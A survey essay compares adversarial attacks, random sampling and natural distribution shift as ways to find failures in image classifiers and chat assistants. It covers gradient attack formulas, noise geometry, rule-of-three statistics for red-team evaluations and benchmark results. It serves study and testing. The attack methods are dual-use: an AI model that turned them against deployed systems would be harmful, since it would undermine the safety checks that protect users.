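# Whether Adversarial Perturbations Are Necessary for Finding Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems

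## Attacks, samples and shifted data as ways to find failures

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples, not from rules written by a programmer, so developers can't tell where it will fail by reading its code and have to test it. They can attack it by changing inputs until it fails, run it on a random sample of the inputs they expect it to receive, or collect new natural data that differ in some way from its training data. Since about 2013, a large body of research has studied attacks, especially *adversarial perturbations*, which are changes to an input, usually small, computed to make the model fail. People disagree about whether testers need these perturbations to learn how a system fails or whether the other methods would find the same faults, partly because they often want different things from a test.

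### One fault, three ways of finding it

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested Google's image classifier Inception-v3 on pictures rendered from 3D models of 30 objects that appear in traffic, such as school buses and fire trucks. Inception-v3 assigns a photograph to one of the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million images, and gets about 77% of test images right. It recognised 83% of the renders when the objects were shown in ordinary upright views, so the use of artificial pictures alone does not explain its failures when the researchers moved and turned the objects.

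The attack used a program to adjust an object's position and rotation, step by step, to raise the classifier's probability for a chosen wrong label. In the median case, 92% of runs made the classifier predict that label.

Random testing exposed the same weakness. Over uniformly random positions and rotations, the classifier was right on a median of only 3.09% of poses per object. The researchers also used these tests to choose the attack's targets, which were the 50 wrong labels that had come up most often for each object.

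The fault also appeared in natural data. Inception-v3 misclassified some web photographs of overturned school buses and similar scenes. A year later, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tested for such failures systematically in *ObjectNet*. They paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph household objects at home, in random rotations, in four kinds of room and from three viewpoints. Without any attack on the models, six classifiers trained on ImageNet scored 40–45% lower on the resulting 50,000 photographs. The gap between the best and worst rotations was 20%.

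The 3.09% figure shows that the fault exists and is broad, but it doesn't measure how often a car's camera would encounter it, because buses on the street are not oriented uniformly at random. The fault has also shrunk since 2018 in at least some models. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave models and people a choice of two labels for each rotated object. People scored 98.9%, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%, and the best of five vision-only networks 70.1%, where guessing gives 50%. About half of the rotated images had already fooled another network, which biases the test somewhat against networks. Strong vision-language models still lost accuracy on upside-down camera views in the robot scenes of *Seeing Across Views* (2025).

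A *failure mode* is a recurring pattern of wrong outputs, such as mislabelling familiar objects in unfamiliar poses, rather than a single error like one mislabelled bus. Testers mainly look for failure modes because a developer can act on a pattern.

### Computing a perturbation

Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, give a standard definition. For a model f and an input x, an adversarial example is the closest x′ for which f(x′) ≠ f(x). "Closest" presupposes some measure of distance; for images a common choice is the largest change to any single pixel value. Attackers often turn the problem round. They fix how much change they will allow and look for the most damaging change within that limit:

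max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here y is the right answer, θ are the model's parameters, S is the set of allowed changes, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's output gets worse. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) showed that most earlier attacks are attempts to solve this one problem.

A *white-box* attacker has the model's weights and can therefore compute the gradient of the loss, which tells how the loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it in a single step:

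x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attack moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, these changes add up to shift the output by εmn, which grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε. A simple classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error under this attack, with ε at a quarter of the range from white to black. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues favoured, takes repeated small steps of this kind. After each step, it returns the result to the allowed set S if it has left, then computes the gradient again.

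A *black-box* attacker sees only outputs, and has to estimate the gradient by trial. Alcorn and colleagues did this for their buses, nudging each pose parameter w both ways and comparing the losses:

∂L/∂w ≈ [L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2)] / h

They had nine parameters, so each step took 18 renders. Working with pixels takes far more queries. An input to Inception-v3 consists of 268,203 numbers, and *Prior Convictions* (2018) says that a single pixel-by-pixel gradient estimate takes 268,204 queries. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) reduced this number by changing all the pixels at once in random directions and averaging those directions, each weighted by the score it produced. A complete attack took a median of 11,550 queries with access to the model's probabilities, and 2.7 million with only the top label. The Boundary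 Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), also uses only the final decision, but it starts with a change so large that the model already fails and shrinks the change while the failure persists.

### Selection is one question, location another

The word "adversarial" tends to imply both that somebody searched for the input and that the input is strange, but an input can have one property without the other. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, and varied only how they chose among them. An ImageNet classifier with 76% accuracy on unmodified images scored 63% when each image got one random rotation and shift, 48% when the researchers tried ten random combinations per image and kept the worst, and 31% when they worked through a grid of 775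 combinations.

Surprisingly, the gradient attack did no better than a single random draw, leaving accuracy at 63%, because it gets stuck at the loss's many low local maxima. Searching for failures therefore does not require gradients. *Adversarial search* is the wider term for any procedure that uses a model's responses to steer towards inputs on which the model fails, and perturbation is one kind. *Red-teaming*, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave before others do, is often a form of adversarial search.

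A search for failures can also use only everyday inputs. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The result is an *error-selected test set*, a set of unaltered or human-written inputs chosen because some model failed on them. The five best of the 18 models they then tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when a question counted only if the model answered four versions of it correctly four times each. Neither figure measures how often models err in ordinary use, because the test includes only questions that some model got wrong.

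The two questions, how the tester picked the input and whether it lies within expected use, give four combinations.

| | Inside expected use | Outside expected use |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | Ordinary ImageNet test photographs: Inception-v3 labels about 77% correctly | Uniformly random object poses in Alcorn and colleagues: a median of 3% correct |
| Searched for | Easy everyday questions in Kelly and colleagues, kept because a model failed | Computed pixel changes in Goodfellow and colleagues: error rises from 1.6% to 99% |

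Where to draw the line between the columns is partly a product decision. *Seeing Across Views* points out that robot operators strictly control how they mount their cameras and usually correct the images, so upside-down views fall outside expected use for many robots. A car, however, may well encounter an overturned bus, though rarely. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places the pose experiments on the boundary between adversarial robustness and generalisation to unfamiliar data.

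*Natural distribution shift* concerns where inputs lie. It is a difference between training data and later data that arises without anyone altering inputs to cause errors. For example, ObjectNet's makers chose its photographs without consulting a model, but the pictures differ considerably from the tidy poses of ImageNet. *Representative sampling* specifies both where inputs lie and how they are chosen, since the tester draws them at random from the system's expected use.

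### What the tester has to supply

All of these methods require some choices in advance. An attacker must choose a target failure and a permitted set of inputs. Mądry and colleagues choose that set first, before any attack or defence. In the bus experiment, the target was a wrong label and the set was every pose within the camera's view, with the object's colours, the lighting and the background fixed. The attack could find pose failures that would surprise its designers, but it could not have found that the model misclassified buses when they were green.

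To find failures by sampling, testers need data on how people use the system and a way to recognise failures. For ImageNet, they can compare the system's answers with a list of correct labels. For a chat assistant, a person or another model may judge the answers by following instructions, and if those instructions omit some kind of harm, it can appear repeatedly in the sample without anyone counting it. Attackers also need a way to recognise failures, but only the kind they set out to cause. Testers who want to sample accidental disturbances, such as sensor noise, also need a probability distribution for them. Scher and Trügler propose modelling this distribution separately for each application, and say that their sampling method suits only inputs with few dimensions.

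With shifted data, the tester has to guess which change matters. Barbu and colleagues guessed rotation, background and viewpoint, and left clutter, occlusion and lighting to later versions. The guess can be fairly crude and still work. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses a model for detecting Covid-19 in chest x-rays whose developers took their positive and negative images from two different collections. The model did very well in testing, partly because it had learned differences between the collections, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. It would have kept doing well on more images from the same two sources, but it did worse on images from elsewhere. A tester could have collected those images on the vague suspicion that hospitals differ, without knowing which differences mattered.

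Attacks, random samples and new natural data can all reveal failures that nobody has imagined, but each has limits. A tester cannot target a specific failure without having thought of it, though a broad target such as "any wrong label" can still produce surprises within the permitted set of inputs. Random samples from real use require no theory about which inputs are dangerous, but a sample of practical size may miss rare failures, and the judge still has to notice those it contains. New natural data can include changes that nobody listed, but only if somebody had a reason to collect it.

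### Four things "necessary" could mean

Someone who calls perturbations necessary, or unnecessary, may have any of four aims in mind.

*Existence* is the easiest to satisfy, because one example is enough to show that a system can fail in a certain way. In the bus case, any of the three methods would have provided one.

*Discovery* means finding a kind of failure that no one expected. Here the demands each method makes in advance count for most.

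The *failure rate* is P(f fails on x), the probability that the system f fails on an input x drawn from a stated distribution D. A successful attack shows that failing inputs exist within the permitted set, but does not by itself show how likely they are under D.

*Assurance* means supporting a claim that a system is safe or secure. Safety against accidents depends on what is likely to happen, while security must account for people who deliberately look for unlikely cases. A search that finds no failures does not prove that a system is safe or secure because, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can be certain that a given attack has found the worst input.

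The main positions in the debate reflect different aims. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that success on natural data can be a "Potemkin village" that unnatural inputs expose. Mądry and colleagues think a security claim should cover every perturbation in a stated set, not just known attacks. Engstrom and colleagues extend the concern beyond security, because a few random rotations are enough to degrade performance substantially. Scher and Trügler, by contrast, argue that the distance to the nearest adversarial example is not a valid measure of robustness to accidents. According to *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), functional testing, unlike security testing, needs ordinary and boundary cases at least as much as adversarial ones. Vandenburgh argues that people should trust a model only if, besides being highly accurate, it would also have been right in similar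 situations that could easily have arisen. Some critics think researchers have focused too much on small perturbations.

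## What probability and geometry say about random testing

The chance that random testing exposes a failure depends on how often that failure occurs among the inputs the tester samples from. Probability gives the number of tests needed to find a failure of a given frequency. Geometry helps explain why random noise almost never triggers some failures that an attacker can find with one gradient.

### How many tests a rare failure takes

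Suppose that a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs in some distribution, and that a tester draws N inputs from it independently. Each input passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

Take a chat assistant that gives a harmful answer to one in every 1,000 requests of a certain kind. AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If they were 520 independent draws, the assistant would pass all of them with probability 0.999^520, or 59%, so the tester would more likely than not see nothing wrong. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this chance of seeing no failure at all for a range of rates and test sizes:

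| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, a tester needs 299 tests if the failure occurs in 1 in 100 tests, 2,995 if it occurs in 1 in 1,000, and nearly 300,000 if it occurs in 1 in 100,000. For a given failure rate, the size of the inputs and the complexity of the model don't change these numbers.

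Testers don't know the true failure rate, but a clean run of N tests lets them estimate an upper limit for it. The usual limit is the rate p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^N = 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small clinical trials, gives the exact solution, which at this level is 1 − 0.05^(1/N). Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is approximately 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 520 clean tests, the limit is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

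The limit is an upper bound, so the true rate may be far lower or even zero. Drug-safety staff apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make some of them look more frequent than they are. Testers can sometimes estimate rates far below 1/N by extrapolating from other features of the results, but not from the count of failures alone.

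Both formulas assume the tests are independent. Kaur points out that benchmark writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, so a model that passes one prompt in a family will probably pass the others. A standard correction divides N by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the ceiling rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

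The ceiling also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar collection, with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. A test that finds no failures on such prompts does not bound the failure rate in ordinary use unless the tester can argue that the two rates are linked. The prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attack traffic that would settle this.

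The same formula applies to an attack, but with a different probability. For example, search procedures in driving simulators are designed to make each run more likely to end in a crash than a random run. In an example with invented numbers, Kaur considers a red-teaming campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts on which unsafe models fail once in 1,000 times and safe ones half as often, it would take about 4,400 results without a failure to lower the odds as much.

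The whole campaign counts as a single test, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. If a campaign succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure is not evidence of whether a model is safe. To find out whether it does, testers have to run the campaign against models they already know to be unsafe and also estimate how often it succeeds against safe ones.

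### Errors in noise point to errors nearby

One simple random test of an image classifier is to add noise to a picture and see whether the label changes. Gaussian noise shifts each pixel value by an independent random amount, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) concluded that adversarial examples are about as close to ordinary images as one should expect, given how often classifiers err under such noise.

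Their argument treats an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. The classifier's *decision boundary* is the surface in this space where its label changes. Suppose that the boundary is flat and lies at distance d from a clean image, where distance means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Noise can push the image across only through its component perpendicular to the boundary, since movement parallel to it never reaches the other side. That component follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. It exceeds d with probability

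μ = Φ(−d/σ)

Here μ is the error rate in noise and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t. Solving for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Ford and colleagues consider an error rate of 1% and σ = 0.1, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The noise therefore has a typical length of σ√3,072, or 5.54, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is.

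If an attacker spread a change of length 0.23 evenly over the image, each number would move by about 0.004, roughly one step on the 256-step scale of ordinary image files. The noise has a standard deviation of about 25 steps. In three dimensions, with an equally simple classifier, noise with the same standard deviation would have a typical length of 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of the noise is parallel to the boundary and has no effect on the label.

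Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already shown that in n dimensions, a change in a random direction must be about √n times as long as the shortest change that alters the label. An attacker who receives m random directions and can choose the worst combination of them needs a change about √(n/m) times the shortest. If m is 1% of n, the factor is ten, whatever the size of the image. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, the factor for a random direction is about 390, so even a little control over the direction makes a large difference. The result also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough, and this condition is strictest for purely random noise.

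The boundaries of neural networks are not flat, so Ford and colleagues measured how well the flat-boundary formula described real ones. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the classifier erred 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, the repeated-step attack that Mądry and colleagues favoured. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, including some trained on noisy images and one trained on attacked images. Most images lay close to the line the formula predicts. The network trained on attacked images departed from it the most, with errors farther away than its performance in noise implied.

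Random testing is therefore more useful than its critics usually allow. A tester who sees a 1% error rate under random noise has good reason to expect an adversarial example nearby, even without computing one, so noise may be enough to show that a weakness exists.

### A theorem that doesn't need a flat boundary

Part of the result holds for any model. Let E be the set of all images on which the classifier errs, whatever its shape, and suppose that noisy copies of some image land in E with a probability μ below one half. According to the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest point in E is at most

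−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

The right-hand side is the same expression as before, and the two sides are equal when E is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If 1% of the noisy copies are errors, the number of copies close to an error is smallest when the errors fill one side of a flat boundary, much as a circle has the shortest perimeter of any shape with a given area.

With an error rate in noise of μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies must be within 0.23 of an error. The more general form of the theorem puts at least 99% of them within 0.47. No network design or training method can exceed these limits without lowering the error rate in noise. Ford and colleagues tested five models and found that the measured distances were close to the theoretical limit.

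However, the theorem is about distances from the noisy copies, and attackers usually start from a clean image. In principle, a clean image could be far from any error even if the noisy copies around it are close to one. The claim that clean images have errors nearby therefore depends on the rough flatness that Ford and colleagues observed in their networks but did not prove for all models.

The inequality also implies that sampling can provide little assurance. Even with very heavy noise (σ = 0.6), a model would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ for the median distance to an error to exceed 5. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take about three quadrillion noisy images, all error-free.

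### Noise that finds nothing

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, also begin with a flat boundary but stress the opposite side of the matter. They consider a boundary at distance ε from an image in n dimensions, and random perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ around it. They prove that a perturbation changes the label with probability at most

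½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

For any fixed ratio of δ to ε, this probability falls exponentially as n grows. If the perturbations are up to five times as long as the distance to the boundary, and the image has 3,072 numbers, the probability is at most about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. Sutton and colleagues extend the argument to distributions of images and to boundaries that bend, provided their slope is limited. In their models, a classifier can simultaneously be accurate on almost all images, stable under almost all random noise, and vulnerable to a small attack on almost every image.

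Their experiments looked for the same combination in real networks. They trained networks to tell apart pairs of classes from three collections: CIFAR-10, pictures of clothing in Fashion-MNIST, and German traffic signs. For each correctly labelled image, they computed the gradient once and looked for the smallest step in that direction, up to a length of 5, that changed the label. They then gave each image on which this attack had worked 2,000 random perturbations, drawn from balls two, five and ten times the size of the attack. In many dimensions almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so nearly all of these perturbations were close to the maximum length. They also ran the largest size on two ready-made ImageNet classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG19. The figures for test images are as follows:

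| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per image | 3,072 | 784 | 2,700 | 150,528 | 150,528 |
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 99.4% | 98.5% | 70.8% | 66.5% |
| Open to the attack | 90.0% | 53.0% | 77.0% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Of these, exposed by noise twice as large | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | – | – |
| Five times as large | 2.6% | 13.4% | 5.1% | – | – |
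| Ten times as large | 40.6% | 57.4% | 36.1% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

The first three columns give medians over several pairs of classes. An image counts as exposed if any of its 2,000 random perturbations changed the label.

On CIFAR-10, the attack worked on 90% of images, but 2,000 random perturbations five times as large caused a failure in only 2.6% of those. For each of the remaining vulnerable images, a tester would see 2,000 tests without a failure and could correctly report that the failure rate under that noise was below about 0.15%. That low rate would not rule out a small change that alters the label, and the attack had found one for each of these images.

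### One formula behind both results

The two papers are consistent because the same formula converts distance to error rate and error rate to distance. If a flat boundary is 0.5 away from an image and the noise has σ = 0.1, the boundary is five standard deviations away and the error rate is μ = Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million. A tester would need about ten million noisy copies of that image for a 95% chance of seeing an error. An attacker who knew the direction to the boundary could cross it by changing each of the image's 3,072 numbers by about two steps out of 256.

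Errors in noise therefore imply that there are adversarial errors nearby, but an absence of errors in noise does not rule them out. How much it does rule out follows from putting the rule of three into the formula for distance. After N clean tests the error rate is probably below 3/N, so a flat boundary is probably no closer than

−σΦ⁻¹(3/N)

With σ = 0.1, 2,000 tests without a failure imply that the boundary is more than about 0.30 away, and two million imply that it is more than about 0.47 away. A thousand times as much testing raises this minimum distance by only 0.17, because the tail of the bell curve falls so steeply.

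The papers also differ in what they hold fixed as images get larger. Ford and colleagues fix σ, the typical change to each number. The total length of the noise then grows with √n, and the error rate does not depend on the number of dimensions. Sutton and colleagues fix the total length, so the change to each number shrinks to about δ/√n. Substituting this value for σ in the formula gives an error rate of approximately Φ(−ε√n/δ), which falls exponentially with n. Sutton and colleagues note that perturbations with a fixed limit on each pixel get longer in proportion to √n, and that this affects their result. The claim that random noise almost never finds the boundary therefore applies to noise whose total length stays within a fixed multiple of the attack's length.

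A tester could respond by increasing the noise. With the boundary still at a distance of 0.5, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.25 increases the error rate to Φ(−2), or 2.3%, and about 130 tests would probably reveal an error. But heavy noise causes many errors of its own. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise of this strength, and it still labelled only 62% of noisy test images correctly. Those failures show that the network handles heavy noise badly, but they support a conclusion about small perturbations only if the boundary is roughly flat from where the noisy images cross it to its closest point to the original image.

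Sutton and colleagues conclude that methods that look for adversarial weaknesses by sampling noise may need exponentially many samples. Randomised smoothing, which *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reviews, instead uses noise to obtain a robustness guarantee. Developers average a classifier's decisions over many noisy copies of an input and use the averaged decision as the output. The guarantee covers only this averaged classifier and does not measure how fragile the original is.

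### Where the flat-boundary prediction fails

The flat-boundary formula can badly underestimate how often noise will cause an error. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with noise ten times the size of the attack, the formula gives each perturbation about a 1.5 in 100 million chance of causing an error. Two thousand perturbations should have exposed errors on about one image in 30,000, but they exposed errors on 41% of images. With noise five times the size of the attack, the formula predicts essentially none, but the experiment found errors on 2.6%. Random noise was still much weaker than the attack, but by a far smaller margin than the theorem gives.

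The attack probably accounts for some of the gap. It followed a single gradient direction, so the length of its step is only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues found that random perturbations no longer than the attack step also changed the labels of a few images, up to 0.26% of the attackable test images for one pair of classes. This shows that the attack did not always find the nearest error.

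Two of their example images give a sense of how large the overshoot might be. For a picture of a cat, the attack had a length of 1.94, and 83 of 2,000 random perturbations ten times as long changed the label. From that rate, the flat-boundary formula gives a distance to the boundary of about 0.6, a third of the attack's length. For a picture of an aeroplane, the attack had a length of 0.39 and 4 of 2,000 random perturbations changed the label, which gives a distance of about 0.2. An overshoot by a factor of two or three would therefore be enough to explain both cases. Halving the distance in the formula can multiply the predicted rate by many thousands, so such errors matter greatly. A stronger attack on the same images would test this explanation.

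Curvature is another likely cause. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the decision boundary near a typical image as nearly flat in most directions and sharply curved in a few, which explains why networks behave much like linear classifiers under moderate random noise. But the noise in this experiment was stronger than that. For the cat, it shifted each number by about a third of the range from black to white. A boundary that looks flat close to an image may curve that far out, and another boundary may lie in between.

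The ImageNet results differ from the CIFAR-10 results in the direction the theory predicts. ImageNet images are about 50 times as large, and noise ten times the size of the attack exposed 1.4% to 2.5% of them, compared with 41% for CIFAR-10. The networks and the number of classes also differed, so image size may not fully explain the difference.

Predictions can also place the nearest error too far away. In an example from Ford and colleagues, a classifier mistook 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture for a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula puts the nearest "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, fairly close to the 0.189 found by an attack aimed at that label. But an attack free to produce any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted from the poodle errors.

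In one case, resistance to attacks did not carry over to random noise. Mądry and colleagues had successfully trained a classifier of handwritten digits to resist small perturbations, but in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 it labelled 78% of digits correctly, against 97% for an ordinary network. Testing only with attacks would have missed this weakness. The classifier had apparently learned to sort pixel values into dark and light by a threshold, which cancels small changes but does not help with large ones.

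### When the margin vanishes

Sutton and colleagues also construct a case in which random testing works well. They imagine two classes of data, each filling half of a high-dimensional ball of radius 1. The flat faces of the two halves are parallel, and the decision boundary runs midway between them. If a gap separates the halves, the chance that a random perturbation changes a label goes to zero as the dimension grows, as in the earlier results.

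If the gap closes, that chance no longer goes to zero. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional half-ball lies close to its flat face, so the typical distance from a data point to the boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For noise of a fixed length, the component towards the boundary shrinks at the same rate. The ratio d/σ, which determines the error rate, therefore approaches a constant. For perturbations drawn from a ball of radius 1, their formula gives a limiting probability of at least 12%. About two dozen random tests, each on a fresh data point, would very probably reveal a failure, even with millions of dimensions.

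They conclude that a margin between the data and the boundary hides adversarial weaknesses from random tests. The margin protects a classifier against ordinary noise, which also keeps noise from revealing how close the boundary is. Few developers would want a classifier with no margin, since it would also err under slight accidental disturbances. Random noise is thus most informative about systems that already fail often under random noise. Random testing may be enough to assess safety against such accidents, but it isn't enough for security, because an attacker can choose the one direction that noise almost never takes.

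### Noise compared with other disturbances

Testing with random noise has nevertheless caught mistakes that attacks missed. Ford and colleagues looked at several published defences for ImageNet classifiers that had seemed to work because they made the gradient vanish, which left standard attacks with no direction to follow. Other researchers later broke these defences. None of the defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so that simple test would have given their inventors reason to doubt their results before anyone devised a better attack.

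Gaussian noise is also only one of many ways an image can be corrupted, and good performance on noisy images is weak evidence of good performance on some of the others. Training on adversarially perturbed images made a CIFAR-10 network more accurate under most kinds of noise and blur. But its accuracy on images with severely altered contrast was 55%, against 86% for an ordinary network, and it also did worse on images with fog. Its developers would not have noticed these losses without testing for them separately.

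An even smaller change caused a larger failure. An ImageNet classifier trained on noisy images scored 57% on pictures with strong Gaussian noise when the researchers added the noise in memory. It scored 10% on the published version of the same test, which was stored as compressed JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference between the two sets of pictures. The difference came from how the files were saved, and no attacker had computed it.

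## Image and text benchmarks that compare attacks with natural shift

Noisy images and attacked images are both altered copies of existing pictures. A developer who worries about accidents also wants to know how a model will handle new, unaltered pictures, and whether tests on altered ones predict that. Several research groups have tested the same models on both kinds of picture. Others instead collect ordinary photographs or questions that some model has already got wrong.

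### 204 classifiers on altered and unaltered pictures

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison at about 100 times the scale of earlier work. It tested 204 pretrained ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions, producing about a billion predictions. The classifiers included 78 ordinary models, 86 that developers had tried to make more robust, for instance by training on attacked or corrupted images, and 30 trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet collection.

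Seven of the test sets contained only unaltered images. ImageNetV2 is a new test set built to reproduce the original ImageNet one. ObjectNet is Barbu and colleagues' collection of household photographs. Two sets consist of single video frames, and two more use the same videos but count each classifier's worst result among about 20 neighbouring frames, which amounts to a small adversarial search over natural images. The seventh, ImageNet-A, consists of images selected because a classifier got them wrong.

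Taori and colleagues altered test images with 38 kinds of corruption, redrawing in other visual styles, and projected gradient descent limited to very small changes (at most 2 of 255 intensity levels per pixel in one version). Many of the corruptions came from ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes ImageNet-C as applying 15 types of disturbance, including blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, to ImageNet's validation images.

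A simple ranking by accuracy on the shifted images would have been misleading, because a better classifier tends to do better on everything. Suppose that one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted images but loses 14 points to the shift, against 5 for the first. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a line through the ordinary models, on a rescaled axis, to predict the shifted accuracy β(x) of a model with standard accuracy x. They called a model's distance above this line its *effective robustness*:

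ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. A training method can raise ρ and still be useless if it lowers both accuracies, so they also computed *relative robustness*, which is how much the method changes a model's acc₂.

The line fitted the ordinary models almost perfectly on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and nearly as well on ObjectNet (0.95). Most methods meant to make classifiers robust left them on or near the line. Training on much more data was the main exception, but the gains were small and inconsistent. The largest gain was for a classifier trained with 300 million extra images, whose accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another network trained on the same images showed no gain.

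They then checked whether classifiers that resisted corruptions or attacks also had effective robustness to natural shifts. These are the correlations for the four sets that simply contain new images:

| Natural test set | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
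| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

They concluded that robustness to synthetic changes is at most weakly predictive of robustness to natural ones. This result is an average, and it has exceptions. On the two sets that score classifiers on the worst neighbouring frame, those trained on attacked images beat the line by an average of 6.7 and 4.9 points. This makes sense, since neighbouring frames differ only slightly, as do an attacked image and its original. The gain mostly didn't lead to better results, because those classifiers had lost so much accuracy to begin with. Among variants of the ResNet-50 network, attack training lowered worst-frame accuracy by an average of 8.5 points on one set and 0.7 on the other.

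On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, one attack-trained network was 22.7 points above the line and 5.7 points more accurate than its counterpart without the training. So attack training sometimes helps with changes that look nothing like an attack, but a developer could not have relied on it to do so.

### What a weak correlation leaves open

It is tempting to read these results as evidence that attacks find only artificial faults. They don't show that, for several reasons.

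The correlations measure whether models that resist attacks better than other models also do better on new photographs. A tester looking for failure modes has one model and wants to know how it fails. If every classifier had the same weakness, and attacks exposed it in all of them, the correlations would miss it because they depend on differences between classifiers.

Correcting for accuracy also removes most of the variation there was to predict. On ImageNetV2, standard accuracy accounts for nearly all the variation among ordinary models, so the correlation of −0.05 describes only the small differences that remain. That is the right comparison for judging whether a robustness method adds anything, but it is weaker evidence about whether the inputs that break a model have something in common.

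Much of the variation in attack robustness came from training against attacks. Such training may fix one fault but leave others unchanged or even make them worse, so its failure to improve robustness to natural shift does not show that the original fault was harmless. Taori and colleagues say their results should not stop research on adversarial examples, which they call a genuine security problem.

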